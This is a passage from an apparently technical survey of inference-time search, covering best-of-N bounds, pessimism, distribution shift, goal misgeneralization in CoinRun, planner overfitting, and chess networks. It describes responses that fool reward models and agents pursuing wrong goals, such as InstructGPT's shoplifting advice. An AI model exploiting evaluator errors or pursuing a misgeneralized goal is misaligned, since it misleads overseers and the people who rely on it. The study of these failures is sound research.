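Once K passes about log M, the data can't support further optimization. The ceiling rises very slowly. If every comparison is relevant, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises it by only about 41%. In practice, the KL budget should grow with the logarithm of the amount of data.

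To test this, they had a 70-billion-parameter gold model label up to 300,000 pairs, trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and ran best-of-N with up to 8,192 samples on new prompts. The best gold score for each amount of data followed the predicted curve, which explained 97–99% of the variation with clean labels and about 95–96% when random noise flipped a third of them. Soft reweighting of the samples produced the same pattern. For the smallest proxy, a plain log M curve fitted almost as well, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the exact formula.

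### Coverage and pessimism

A scaling law describes averages over many prompts. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Audrey Huang and her coauthors fix a single prompt x and ask how far the returned response falls short of a good comparison policy π_c in true expected reward. Two quantities determine the answer. One is the reward model's root-mean-square error ε(x), measured on responses drawn from the base policy. The other is a coverage coefficient:

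C(x) = the average of π_c(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) over responses y drawn from π_c

A large C means poor coverage. Suppose one in ten of the base policy's responses is good, and π_c gives only good responses, in the same relative proportions as the base policy. Each good response is then ten times as likely under π_c, so C = 10. If only one in a hundred were good, C would be 100.

For rewards between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants, the shortfall of best-of-N is at most about

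C·log(1/ε)/N + √N·ε

The first term is the risk that none of the N samples is good enough, and it shrinks as N grows. The second is the risk of choosing a response that the evaluator overrates, and it keeps growing with N. Huang et al. also construct cases where the second term is unavoidable, so the decline at large N doesn't come from a loose proof.

The best N is roughly (C/ε)^(2/3). In the citation example, C is 10 and ε is √0.001, or about 0.032, so the formula gives an N of about 46, close to the true optimum of 44. The bound is loose, though, and allows a much larger shortfall than the actual 5%.

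Even with the best choice of N, the shortfall of best-of-N can be as large as about (C·ε²)^(1/3). A better method can reduce this to about √(C·ε²), which is smaller when the error is small. No method can guarantee a smaller shortfall than that on every problem, however much computing it uses. Best-of-N does worse because a developer has to raise N to find good responses but lower it to avoid the evaluator's mistakes.

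The alternative uses *pessimism*, the principle of scoring a candidate low where the evaluator may be wrong. Huang's team replaces exponential tilting with a linear rule:

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · max(0, (r(x, y) − λ)/β)

Here r is the reward model's score and λ is a cutoff, chosen so that the probabilities sum to one. The algorithm draws N samples and uses their scores to estimate λ. It then goes through samples one at a time, accepting each with probability proportional to its weight, and returns the first it accepts.

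The linear rule limits how much the evaluator can promote any one response. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, exponential tilting can raise the probability of a top-scoring response relative to a zero-scoring one by a factor of about 22,000, while the linear rule multiplies any response's probability by at most 11. Responses that fool the evaluator and make up 0.1% of the base policy's output could therefore make up at most 1.1% of the answers, however large N is. The guarantee reaches the best possible rate if β suits the prompt, and it holds however many samples are taken.

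In experiments with Phi-3-Mini, a small language model, on grade-school math problems, the benefit of pessimism depended on the reward model. With the weakest of four reward models, best-of-8,192 left accuracy 5.6% below the base model's, while the pessimistic method was 0.9% above it. With the largest reward model, best-of-N gained 13.1% and the pessimistic method 12.4%. Pessimism seems to protect against a bad evaluator while giving up little accuracy with a better one. But the comparison somewhat favored the pessimistic method, because the researchers picked its best β and kept N fixed at 8,192 for best-of-N.

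Pessimism requires some sign that the evaluator may be wrong. The linear rule uses a response's rarity under the base policy. Other methods train several reward models and treat responses as less reliable when the models disagree. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses a single, unmodified reward model and adapts an idea from curiosity-driven exploration, which normally gives an agent a bonus for novelty. The paper instead treats unfamiliarity as a reason for caution.

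### When win rate is the goal

Sriraman and Block defend plain best-of-N. They object that researchers usually train reward models on comparisons between pairs of responses and judge the results the same way, so the size of a reward may mean little. Multiplying every score by ten changes the squared error but not which response best-of-N returns. They measure success by *win rate*, the probability that the returned response beats one from the base policy, and the evaluator's error by how often it ranks a pair wrongly.

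Under these definitions, they prove that best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal up to a logarithmic factor. Its shortfall is at most about

N·ε_pw·log(1/ε_pw) + E_M(π_c ‖ π_ref), with M = N/log(1/ε_pw)

where ε_pw is the rate of ranking errors. The term E_M measures how much of the comparison policy's probability lies beyond M times the base policy's. In the citation example, π_c makes good responses exactly ten times as likely, so this term vanishes once M reaches 10. The first term still grows with N, and so Sriraman and Block agree that best-of-N overoptimizes when N is too large.

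Their remedy is simpler than the linear rule. The system draws N samples, keeps the top 1/M of them by score, and returns one of those at random. With M = 10 and many samples, responses that fool the evaluator make up 1% of the top tenth, so the assistant gives a good answer 99% of the time. Best-of-N reaches only 95%, even with its ideal N. Drawing extra samples also does no harm under this rule. But with M = 1,000, almost all of the top group would be responses that fool the evaluator. The developer still has to choose a cutoff, and the right one depends on how common good responses are.

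The two papers reach different conclusions about best-of-N, but their theorems don't conflict, because Huang's concern average reward and Sriraman and Block's concern win rate. Huang's worst cases depend on a small set of responses that the base policy rarely produces and whose true rewards differ greatly from the evaluator's scores. Misjudging these responses can change average reward a lot but hardly affects the win rate. For example, a policy that always returns a response better than 99% of the base policy's output has a nearly perfect win rate of 99%, even if the best one in a thousand responses have a hundred times the reward. Sriraman and Block also show that a low rate of ranking errors can't guarantee a high average reward, and that Huang's pessimistic method can do much worse than theirs on win rate.

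When every response is either right or wrong, the two measures agree up to a constant factor, and both papers find that well-tuned best-of-N is close to optimal. This may explain why best-of-N held up so well in Huang's experiments, which all scored answers as correct or incorrect.

For general helpfulness, win rate is probably the better measure, since the developer has little evidence except comparisons. It is a poor measure of safety because a response slightly worse than the alternative and one that does serious harm each count as one loss. A developer worried about rare, severe failures needs some estimate of how bad they are, and should give more weight to the results on average reward.

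Neither paper handles cyclic preferences, where a group prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. This can happen even when each member of the group is consistent, and no single score per response can represent it. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang, 2026) has the evaluator compare the sampled responses in pairs, then computes a random mixture of them that no other mixture beats according to those comparisons. Even without a numerical reward, the guarantee again depends on the evaluator's error multiplied by a coverage coefficient, and the paper proves that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

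### What distribution shift does to each term

Huang's analysis and Sriraman and Block's both hold the prompt fixed, so their theorems apply to any prompt but take the evaluator's error on that prompt, ε, as given. A developer who measures ε on familiar requests can't use that value in the formula for an unfamiliar one.

To connect the two, a theorem has to compare distributions. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) bounds the reward model's error on a policy's outputs using its error on its own training distribution and a coefficient for how far the policy's prompts and responses have moved from that distribution. The basic inequality behind bounds of this type is

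average error in use ≤ √(A × mean squared error in training)

where A is the average, over the cases met in use, of how many times more common each case is in use than in training. Suppose a research field makes up 0.1% of the training data and the reward model's typical error is 0.02. If the field grows to 10% of requests, and nothing else changes, A is about 11 and the error could reach 0.07. If every request comes from that field, A is 1,000 and the bound is 0.63, which is almost useless for a reward between 0 and 1. If the field never appeared in training, A is infinite. The theorem excludes that case by assuming that the policy produces nothing impossible under the training distribution. Its guarantee therefore stops where inputs become truly new.

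Best-of-N can make a response up to N times as likely, so it can also multiply the evaluator's average error on a prompt by up to N. If that error is already larger because the prompt is unfamiliar, selection can increase it further.

Shift can also reduce coverage, because a base policy usually gives fewer good answers on topics it knows less well. The two changes call for opposite adjustments to N. In the citation example, they look like this:

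| Kind of request | Good responses | Responses that fool the evaluator | Best N | Success at best N | Success at N = 44 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 10% | 0.1% | 44 | 95% | 95% |
| Coverage falls | 1% | 0.1% | 239 | 72% | 34% |
| Evaluator error grows | 10% | 1% | 23 | 73% | 64% |
| Both | 1% | 1% | 69 | 25% | 23% |

The developer needs more samples when good responses become rarer, and fewer when the evaluator becomes less reliable. If both happen, no value of N gets success above about 25%. A single sample from the base policy would succeed only 1% of the time, so an imperfect search can still be well worth running. She would have to check some answers to the new requests by hand to find out which row applies.

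The scaling law from Aouad and colleagues suggests a gentler decline. In their theory, p is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt, and it roughly measures how well preference data carries over between prompts. The bound on the gain depends on log(1 + 2pM), where M is the number of comparisons. With 300,000 comparisons, reducing p from 10% to 0.1% lowers the bound only from 4.7 to 3.6 standard deviations of the true reward. This estimate is too optimistic because the model assumes that each response has one fixed quality and that a prompt only determines which responses are allowed. Under that assumption, old labels may be scarce for a new prompt but never misleading, whereas a real reward model can confidently apply a preference it learned on one kind of prompt to another kind where it is wrong.

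Pessimism based on rarity has a related weakness on new topics, where the evaluator may misjudge the base policy's most common responses. It treats common responses as safe because the theorems measure the evaluator's error on those responses. When Xu and colleagues asked models for works from 2025, nearly all the citations were invalid. If a reward model scored such citations as real, caution about rare responses wouldn't lower their scores. The system would also need some measure of how much the prompt differs from those the evaluator was trained on.

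## Planning agents in changed environments

Reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by trial and error to earn reward, allows cleaner tests of search than language tasks do. In a video game or robot simulation, researchers know the true reward exactly. They can train an agent, move a wall or a goal, turn planning on or off, and measure the effect.

### The agent that ran past the coin

In the video game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a policy on randomly generated levels where the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. When they then put the coin in random places, the agent still avoided the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored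 the coin and ran to the end of the level.

In *goal misgeneralization*, an agent in a changed environment keeps its skills but behaves as though it had a different goal. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, also require that the agent still be capable of the intended task, meaning that a little extra tuning would get it to do it. One of their examples shows how this differs from ordinary failure. An agent had learned to visit colored spheres in the right order by following an expert bot. When the researchers flipped its view upside down, it got stuck, which is a loss of skill. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visits the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed that bot competently, was penalized repeatedly, and scored far worse than a random policy. Its inputs included its past rewards, so it had the information it needed to change course.

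The training reward was correct in both experiments. In CoinRun, "run right" and "get the coin" earned the same points on every training level, and running right was apparently easier to learn. An agent can also learn the wrong goal when that goal matches the reward only imperfectly. In another of Langosco's games, the agent earned reward only for opening chests, each of which used up a key. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. Then, in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, though half the keys were useless.

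Placing the coin at random on just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the CoinRun failure. Shah and colleagues also found that more varied levels prevent it, but they note that a developer has to anticipate which features will change. The developer could also miss the failure by looking only at success rates. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the standard agent got the moved coin on 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent got it on 55.50%. The small difference may only reflect the standard agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

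### Would search have found the coin?

Now suppose the agent has a planner with an exact simulator of the game and the true reward. If the planner can search far enough ahead to reach the coin, it will find the coin wherever it is, because only plans that reach the coin earn points. Otherwise, the planner has to rely on a value function learned in training.

Langosco and colleagues examined such a value function, a second network called the critic, whose estimates the policy learns from during training. Across 950 images, the critic's estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them.

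To see how this would affect a planner, suppose that each step of delay reduces a reward by 5% and that the critic values every position as if the coin were at the wall. The planner looks five steps ahead, and the wall is ten steps to the right. If the coin is five steps to the left, the planner fetches it, because doing so scores 10 × 0.95⁵, or 7.7, while heading right scores 10 × 0.95¹⁰, or 6.0. If the coin is six steps to the left, no five-step plan reaches it. Heading left then scores 10 × 0.95²⁰, or 3.6, because the critic counts the fifteen steps back to the wall, so the planner runs to the wall, just as the policy did.

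Even an unlimited view might not help a planner whose reward model was learned from the same levels. The data don't show whether the coin or the wall earned the points, so the planner could search perfectly and still go to the wall. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) adds that when a planner's reward model is systematically biased, predicting the effects of its actions more accurately can make things worse, because it then plans more competently toward the wrong goal.

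The policy and the critic had learned different wrong goals. When the researchers made the end wall passable, the policy ran through it all 114 times it got there, although the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall. A planner guided by the critic would probably have stopped at the wall. A developer could treat such a disagreement as a warning, but she could not have learned about the coin from either network.

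### A correct map and outdated values

In *Improving Robustness of AlphaZero Algorithms to Test-Time Environment Changes*, Tamassia and Böhmer (2025) tested a planner with an exact model, the true reward and an outdated value function. Like its predecessor AlphaGo, AlphaZero has a network that suggests moves and evaluates positions. It searches with *Monte Carlo tree search*, which adds positions to a tree one at a time and averages the network's estimate for each new position into the values of the positions leading to it.

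The agent trained in an 8×8 maze with two walls, each with a gap at one end. For the test, the researchers moved the gaps and gave the planner the exact layout of the new maze. The reward for reaching the goal was still 1. When both gaps switched sides, the standard search did badly even with a fairly large budget. Ignoring the network's suggested moves improved results in some of the less altered mazes, but they were still poor.

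The cause was the high value the network assigned to the route that used to be open. Moving into a wall leaves the agent where it is, without penalty, so the search can use its whole budget on plans that repeatedly push against the wall. Each push lowers a plan's estimated value only by the 5% discount for delay. If the network assigns the open route half the value of the blocked one, a plan needs 14 pushes before its estimated value falls below that of the open route.

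Tamassia and Böhmer made three changes to the search. It skips moves that return to a position already on the path, keeps the useful part of its tree from one step to the next, and follows the highest estimates instead of spreading its effort. With these changes, the agent performed optimally in every test with the same network and the same maze. Blocking loops mattered most. Without it, scores in the reversed mazes fell to about zero at every search budget, and the agent never got past the obstacle even with a tree of 512 positions.

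A planner with the right rules and the right reward can therefore still fail if its search can't detect that the value function is wrong. The mazes were tiny and fully predictable, though, and didn't change again during the test. Keeping the old tree could do harm in an environment that keeps changing.

### Taking MuZero apart

Unlike AlphaZero, MuZero learns its own model of how the game responds to moves. It uses search to compute the targets its policy learns from, and to choose actions both while gathering training data and at test time. In *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) removed this search piece by piece on eight tasks, including Atari games, simulated robots, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, and Go on a small board. In the table, 0% is the performance of an untrained agent and 100% is that of the full system.

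| Where the agent uses full search | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere (one step of lookahead for learning targets) | 46.7% |
| Learning targets only | 68.5% |
| Actions during training only | 66.7% |
| Learning targets and actions during training | 90.3% |
| All of these, plus actions at test time | 100% |

On most familiar tasks, training had already stored most of the benefit of search in the weights. Without search at test time, the agent scored at least 87% on six of the eight tasks, but only 55.5% on Go and 32.6% on Acrobot, where it has to swing a jointed pendulum upright.

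Search can add much more when a policy's direct answers are poor. *Breaking the Performance Ceiling in Reinforcement Learning*, InstaDeep's summary of its NeurIPS 2025 study, covers 17 tasks in which several agents coordinate, for example in a warehouse. Thirty seconds of search improved on the best trained policies by 45% on average, and by up to 126%. These tests didn't change the environment after training.

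Hamrick and colleagues tested generalization in Minipacman, a simplified Pac-Man. They trained agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes, then tested them on new mazes from the same generator and on a hand-designed maze in a different style. At test time, each agent planned with either its learned model or the game's real simulator.

With the learned model, more search helped very slightly up to 125 simulated paths, then performance dropped sharply as prediction errors built up along the longer paths. With the simulator, search helped more, especially for agents that had trained on few mazes. But performance leveled off well below that of agents trained directly on the test mazes, and it began to fall at 3,125 paths. Planning with a good model could make up for a small shift but didn't produce strong generalization by itself.

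Since the simulator made no prediction errors, the remaining fault had to lie in the policy and the value function that guided the search. Hamrick's team found evidence that the value function was at fault in a harsher test, which replaced MuZero's search with one that tries every action in turn and ignores the policy's suggestions. Performance collapsed, even with the real simulator. In Sokoban, trying all five moves and picking the one with the highest estimate did much worse than following the policy. The team attributes this to the value function being least accurate for moves the policy rarely makes, which makes a search that considers all of them prone to overoptimization.

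Hamrick and colleagues conclude that planning suffers when the policy and value function don't generalize, but that it is unclear why an agent would need a planner if they did. This holds for agents like MuZero, whose planner relies on both networks, but a planner doesn't have to rely on either.

### Planning toward a given goal

In *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data*, Sobal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a planner with no policy or value function. They trained a model on reward-free recordings of movement to convert each image into a list of numbers and predict how an action changes that list. At test time, the researcher supplies an image of the goal, and the planner tries action sequences in the model and picks the one whose predicted states come closest to the goal. The team compared the planner with five methods that train policies on the same recordings.

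All the methods could reach 100% success in a single fixed maze. When Sobal and colleagues trained them on a few mazes and tested them on new layouts, only the planner succeeded reliably, even with just five training mazes. The policies succeeded less often the more the new layouts differed from the training mazes.

The policies did better than the planner in a familiar environment. In a simple world of two rooms joined by a door, with plenty of good recordings, they succeeded 86–100% of the time and the planner 79.6%. When no recording passed through the door, the planner fell to 34% and four of the five policies fell to 8–26%. The fifth, HILP, which learns to move in chosen directions instead of toward particular goals, stayed at 100%. But HILP did poorly in the new mazes, so robustness to one kind of shift is little evidence of robustness to another.

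The planner also handled a new task better than HILP did. Reversing the sign of the objective made it flee from a pursuer instead of seeking a goal, without retraining. Marino and colleagues saw the same advantage when they gave their iterative policy new value estimates.

The difference from the Minipacman results probably comes from what each system had to learn. The rules of movement are the same in every maze, so a model can learn them from a few layouts. The value of a position depends on the whole layout, so it changes when a wall moves. Sobal's planner was given the goal and didn't have to learn those values, though it still used a learned measure of distance. Planning also made evaluation about 100 times slower. All the tests involved simple navigation, so the advantage may not carry over to physical robots.

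### Planning now or planning in advance

An agent with a learned model can also plan ahead of time. In *background planning*, it amortizes the planning by using the model during training to generate simulated experience, which it uses to update its value function. It later acts on the value function directly. In *decision-time planning*, the agent looks ahead from its current situation before each action. *A Look at Value-Based Decision-Time vs. Background Planning Methods Across Different Settings* (Alver and Precup, 2022) compares the two.

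When a problem is small enough to store a separate value for every state and action, both kinds of planning provably perform equally well once the learned models are good enough that planning in them gives optimal behavior. Experiments showed the same result, including when the goal moved and the agents kept learning.

With neural networks, decision-time planning did better. Alver and Precup used grid worlds where the agent has to reach a goal without stepping in lava. The two agents had the same networks and differed only in how they planned. Both trained on grids with a difficulty of 0.35, where difficulty controls how much lava lies in the way. The test grids had their rows and columns swapped, and their difficulties ranged from 0.25 to 0.45. The decision-time planner did significantly better at every difficulty. It also adapted better when the agents continued training on the new grids.

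Alver and Precup give two reasons why decision-time planning can do better than background planning. First, the model generates wrong experience early in training, and using it to update a shared network can do lasting damage. A bad lookahead at decision time leads to one bad choice but doesn't change the value function. Second, a decision-time planner can choose better actions in an unfamiliar grid than its value function alone would, while a background planner would need more training there.

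The results can't show how much each reason contributes. The background planner was already worse on the training grids, so some of its gap on the new ones probably comes from worse training rather than the lack of search at test time. The researchers also chose environments where good models are easy to learn, which removes one of the main difficulties of planning at decision time.

### When planning makes an agent worse

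Researchers have long known that a planner can exploit errors in its model. Arumugam, Abel and colleagues (2018), in *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, call this *planner overfitting* and show that considering fewer plans can help. Suppose the planner may only choose from a restricted set of policies. Their theorem bounds how far its choice falls short of the best possible policy:

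shortfall ≤ (value of the best policy − value of the best policy in the set) + 2 × (the model's largest error about any policy in the set)

Enlarging the set lowers the first term but can raise the second, much as a larger N does in best-of-N. One way to restrict the set is to give distant rewards less weight in planning. In randomly generated problems with ten states, an intermediate weight worked best, and the best planning range grew as the model was trained on more data.

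This suggests that better models should make planning more useful. Chang, Henaff and colleagues (2026), in *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argue that model accuracy is not enough. They begin with a case where the model and the value function are both perfect. An agent moves along a chain of states with A possible actions at each. One action moves it forward, and any other traps it forever with no reward. The only reward is at the end of the chain. The planner samples m random sequences of n actions and looks for one with a value above zero. Only one sequence in Aⁿ avoids the trap, so the chance of finding it is

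1 − (1 − 1/Aⁿ)ᵐ

With 10 actions and 1,000 random samples, the chance of sampling the best sequence is 0.63 for sequences of three actions and about 10⁻⁷ for sequences of ten. An agent that compared single actions by their correct values would never make a mistake. Looking further ahead can therefore make a random search far worse, even when all its information is correct. Practical planners reduce the problem by sampling partly from a trained policy, and they often look only about three steps ahead.

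Chang's team then turned to two leading agents with similar networks and training objectives. One, TD-MPC2, plans before each action. The other, MR.Q, learns a model of its environment only to help train its networks, and acts directly from its policy. The researchers added TD-MPC2's planner to MR.Q and removed it from TD-MPC2. The planner scores a sequence by adding the predicted rewards for three steps to an estimate of everything after them:

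V = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³Q(s₃, π(s₃))

Here γ is the discount for delay, s₃ the predicted state after three steps, π the trained policy, and Q the value function.

Across 17 simulated control tasks, planning lowered MR.Q's score on 16 and raised TD-MPC2's on 12. The accuracy of their models doesn't explain the difference. On a task where a humanoid has to stand up, planning lowered MR.Q's score by 757 points out of a possible 1,000 and raised TD-MPC2's by 234, even though MR.Q's error in predicting the value of a plan was about a tenth of TD-MPC2's.

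The cause lay in how the value function learns. Both agents update it toward the target

r + γQ(s′, π(s′))

where s′ is the next state and π(s′) is the action the policy would take there. When a planner chooses the agent's actions, the agent may never take π(s′). If the value function overrates that action, no real outcome corrects it, and the update passes the error on to the state before. The planner then steers toward the overrated states. Using the planner to compute the targets would remove the mismatch, but it would take a separate search for every example in a training batch, typically 256 of them.

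Measurements supported this account. Adding planning to MR.Q inflated its value estimates in nearly every environment. Ant, a task with a four-legged walker, was the only one where planning helped MR.Q, and it had the least inflation. TD-MPC2 had less inflation overall, but its inflation was high on the five tasks where planning hurt its performance.

### The lowest of ten estimates

To remedy this, Chang's team trained ten value functions and pessimistically used the lowest of their estimates, both for the training targets and for scoring plans. They named the new agent MRS.Q.

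Taking the minimum penalizes unfamiliar actions most, because the value functions tend to disagree about them. If the ten estimates have independent, normally distributed errors, the lowest is on average about 1.5 standard deviations below their mean. This lowers an action's score by about 1.5 points if the standard deviation is 1 point, and by about 31 points if it is 20.

Chang and colleagues tested the agents on more than 50 tasks from three collections. They split one collection by whether the simulated humanoid had hands. Higher scores are better, and the Gym column uses a different scale from the others.

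| Agent | Gym | DeepMind Control | Humanoid, no hands | Humanoid, hands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR.Q, no planning | 1.46 | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| MR.Q with planning added | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| TD-MPC2 | 0.41 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.22 |
| MRS.Q | 1.54 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.58 |

Using two value functions instead of ten lowered MRS.Q's score by 0.63 on Gym and by 0.40 on the humanoid with hands. Averaging all ten instead of taking their minimum when scoring plans lowered it by 0.33 and 0.19, so the minimum matters in planning as well as in training. Other teams have tried to train the policy to match the planner's actions, but their agents did worse than MRS.Q on three of the four sets. Chang's team suspects that the planner's choices change too quickly during training to be a good target.

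This is strong evidence that inflated values caused much of the problem. The evidence that planning itself helps is more mixed. Compared with MR.Q, which doesn't plan, MRS.Q scored almost twice as high on the humanoid with hands, only slightly higher on Gym, and slightly lower on DeepMind Control. MRS.Q also needs much more computation, and some of its gains may come from a few other changes to its settings.

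Chang's agents trained and acted in the same environments, and the unfamiliar inputs came from the planner's choices. An ensemble might not help much when the coin is moved, because Langosco's agents made the same mistake in repeated training runs with different random starting points. Ten value functions trained on those levels would probably all rate the wall highly, and so would their minimum. Shah and colleagues suggest keeping many models that fit the training data and deferring to a human when they disagree. That would catch the problem only if at least one model had learned to value the coin.

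### From simulated control to human preferences

Simulated tasks are good for finding out which part of a system failed, because researchers can replace a learned model with the real simulator, as Hamrick's team did, or compare value estimates with the rewards that followed, as Chang's team did. Search in these tasks favors options whose value is overestimated, as best-of-N does with language models. Errors that build up over many predicted steps matter less when an evaluator scores a finished answer, but they could matter a great deal for an assistant that plans a long series of actions.

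Average scores on these tasks are weak evidence of how well an agent will follow preferences that forbid rare, serious harm. Falling in one episode out of a thousand barely lowers a simulated robot's average score, but an assistant that gives dangerous advice at the same rate may be unacceptable. The goal misgeneralization experiments also don't show how common goal misgeneralization is, because researchers designed many of them to produce it.

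A larger difference is that no simulator can supply the true reward for a human preference. Shah and colleagues discuss InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model fine-tuned on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless. It gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. The model may have learned to be informative from mostly innocent questions and then done the same for a harmful one, which would be goal misgeneralization. But the raters had instructions during training to put helpfulness first, so they might have preferred the harmful answer, and Shah and colleagues couldn't determine which explanation was right. If the raters would have preferred a refusal, a run-time search using a reward model that had learned this preference could have selected one. If they would have preferred the advice, searching with a reward model trained on their ratings would have made such answers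 more likely.

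## Board games: the same network with and without search

In a board game, researchers can vary the amount of search without changing the network's weights. The program has the exact rules, which also determine who won, so no one needs a learned model of the true reward. Researchers measure search in *visits*, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move. With one visit, the program does no search and plays the move its policy ranks first.

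### Chess without looking ahead

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, asked how much of a chess engine's search a network could store in its weights. They took 10 million games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish 16, a leading chess engine, use search to estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in each position. They then trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the resulting 15.3 billion estimates. To play, the program predicts the chance of winning after each legal move and picks the move with the highest, without working through the opponent's replies.

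The largest network had 270 million parameters and earned a rating of 2895 in fast games against humans, which is grandmaster level. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles. Memorization can't explain this, because only 1.33% of the puzzle positions were in the training data. Against other programs, its rating was only 2299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest this rating is lower because humans resign lost games, while programs play on, and because programs may exploit the network's occasional tactical mistakes more. They also suggest that the two ratings may not be comparable.

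Two weaknesses in the network required workarounds. The network receives only the current position as input, so it can't detect when a move would repeat an earlier position and draw the game. It also sometimes switched between winning plans without finishing any. When its top five moves all had a predicted winning chance above 99%, the team checked them with Stockfish and played Stockfish's choice, so even this player used a little search at run time.

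The same study tested two programs that had learned by playing against themselves, AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, with and without their usual tree search. The ratings below are on the Elo scale, where a player with a 400-point lead is expected to score about 10 points out of 11. In the middle column, the program uses only its value network to choose a move.

| Program | Policy network only | Value network only | 400 search simulations per move |
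|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |

In ordinary chess, search greatly improves even a strong network. Leela with search is rated 566 Elo points above its policy alone, enough to score about 96% of the points in a match between the two.

### Unfamiliar positions and new rules

In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a similar network to copy Stockfish's best move, then tested it outside its training range. They had removed from the training data every position with extra pieces gained by promoting pawns, such as a third queen, so the network first saw such positions in testing.

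The network's moves were always legal on familiar positions and at least 96% legal on five unfamiliar sets. On a sixth set, of artificial boards with up to 15 white knights, 90.2% of its moves were legal. The quality of its moves fell much more. It chose Stockfish's top move in 56% of ordinary test positions but only about 30% of those with extra pieces. This measure is rough, since a position can have several good moves. Still, a developer who checked only for legal moves would have missed most of the decline.

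Full games give better evidence. Mészáros and colleagues entered the network in tournaments against Stockfish at its five weakest settings. In standard chess, it finished third of six, 115 rating points above the third-weakest setting. In Chess960, which shuffles the pieces on the back row, it finished fifth, 124 points below that setting. Its expected score against that setting therefore fell from about two-thirds to one-third.

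On Lichess, however, the rating of Mészáros's network hardly changed between standard chess (1550) and Chess960 (1571). The team's explanation is that human opponents also rely on memorized openings and familiar patterns, so the shuffled starting position weakens their play too, while Stockfish searches for the best move in the same way in both games. This suggests that search loses less strength under a moderate shift, but the two sides used different networks as well as different amounts of search, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of search.

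The last game was Horde, in which White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing them all. The network finished last, although it won 76 of its 250 games as Black, pursuing a goal it had never trained for. Ordinary Stockfish can't play Horde, because it searches for checkmate and White has no king. As with Sobal's planner, someone had to supply the new goal, so the researchers used a version of Stockfish with the rules of Horde built in.

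### Look-ahead inside the network

Readers of Millidge's post had disagreed about whether a trained policy might learn to run a search of its own. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) gives direct evidence that one does something similar. The team studied Leela's policy network with no outside search, using 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker one didn't.

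Leela's network keeps a separate list of numbers for each square of the board. For each puzzle, the researchers slightly altered the board, ran the network on both versions, and copied one square's numbers from the altered run into the original. If this lowered the probability the network gave to the right move, that square held information the network needed. The square where the player's second move would land was unusually important. In a middle layer, replacing its numbers had an average effect equivalent to cutting the probability of the right first move from 50% to 13%. Apart from the square where the first move lands and the one changed on the altered board, the most important other square had an effect equivalent to a cut from 50% to about 37%.

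Jenner and colleagues also found a component that carries information from the square of the player's second move to the square of the first. Setting a single number in this component to zero, out of about 1.5 million of the same type, could sharply reduce the network's confidence in the right move. A simple classifier could predict the player's second move from the network's internal numbers with 92% accuracy. The team doesn't claim that the network looks ahead in every position, and they chose puzzles where look-ahead was likely.

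*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) traced the effect further and found that the network represents moves up to seven turns ahead, counting each player's turn separately, though the seventh only faintly. The network also considers more than one line of play. When Cruz disrupted the squares that mattered for one line, it often switched to another. How far ahead it looks and which components it uses depend heavily on the type of position.

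An amortized system, which only evaluates a learned function, can still do some planning inside that function. Unlike run-time search, this internal look-ahead relies entirely on what the network has learned, including how the pieces move and which outcomes are good. The network also has a fixed number of layers, 15 in this case, so it can't do more computation for a harder position. Millidge's doubt about powerful internal search was reasonable on this evidence, but a policy's behavior on new inputs may depend on more than stored responses.

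Internal look-ahead doesn't always determine the move either. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read out the move Leela's network would have played if it had stopped at each layer. In 8,648 puzzles, the readout from an earlier layer gave the winning move, but the final output was a different move. The look-ahead components were still working in these puzzles. 87% of the solutions involved a sacrifice, and the network usually played a quieter move instead.

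The team suspected that the network had learned to prefer safe play. They tested this by shifting the network's internal numbers so that it gave less weight to the opponent's threats. This recovered 71.7% of the lost solutions but made the network fail some puzzles it had solved before. The preference for safe play, which is sensible in most games, had apparently overridden a correct calculation in unusual positions.

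### When search corrects the policy

Sandmann and colleagues then gave the same network its usual tree search on those 8,648 puzzles. The program played the right first move in the following share of them:

| Visits | 1 | 8 | 32 | 128 | 800 | 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct first move | 0% | 53.7% | 78.3% | 92.0% | 97.8% | 99.1% |

The first figure is zero because the researchers selected puzzles that the policy got wrong. Search with only eight visits fixes more than half of these errors without changing the weights.

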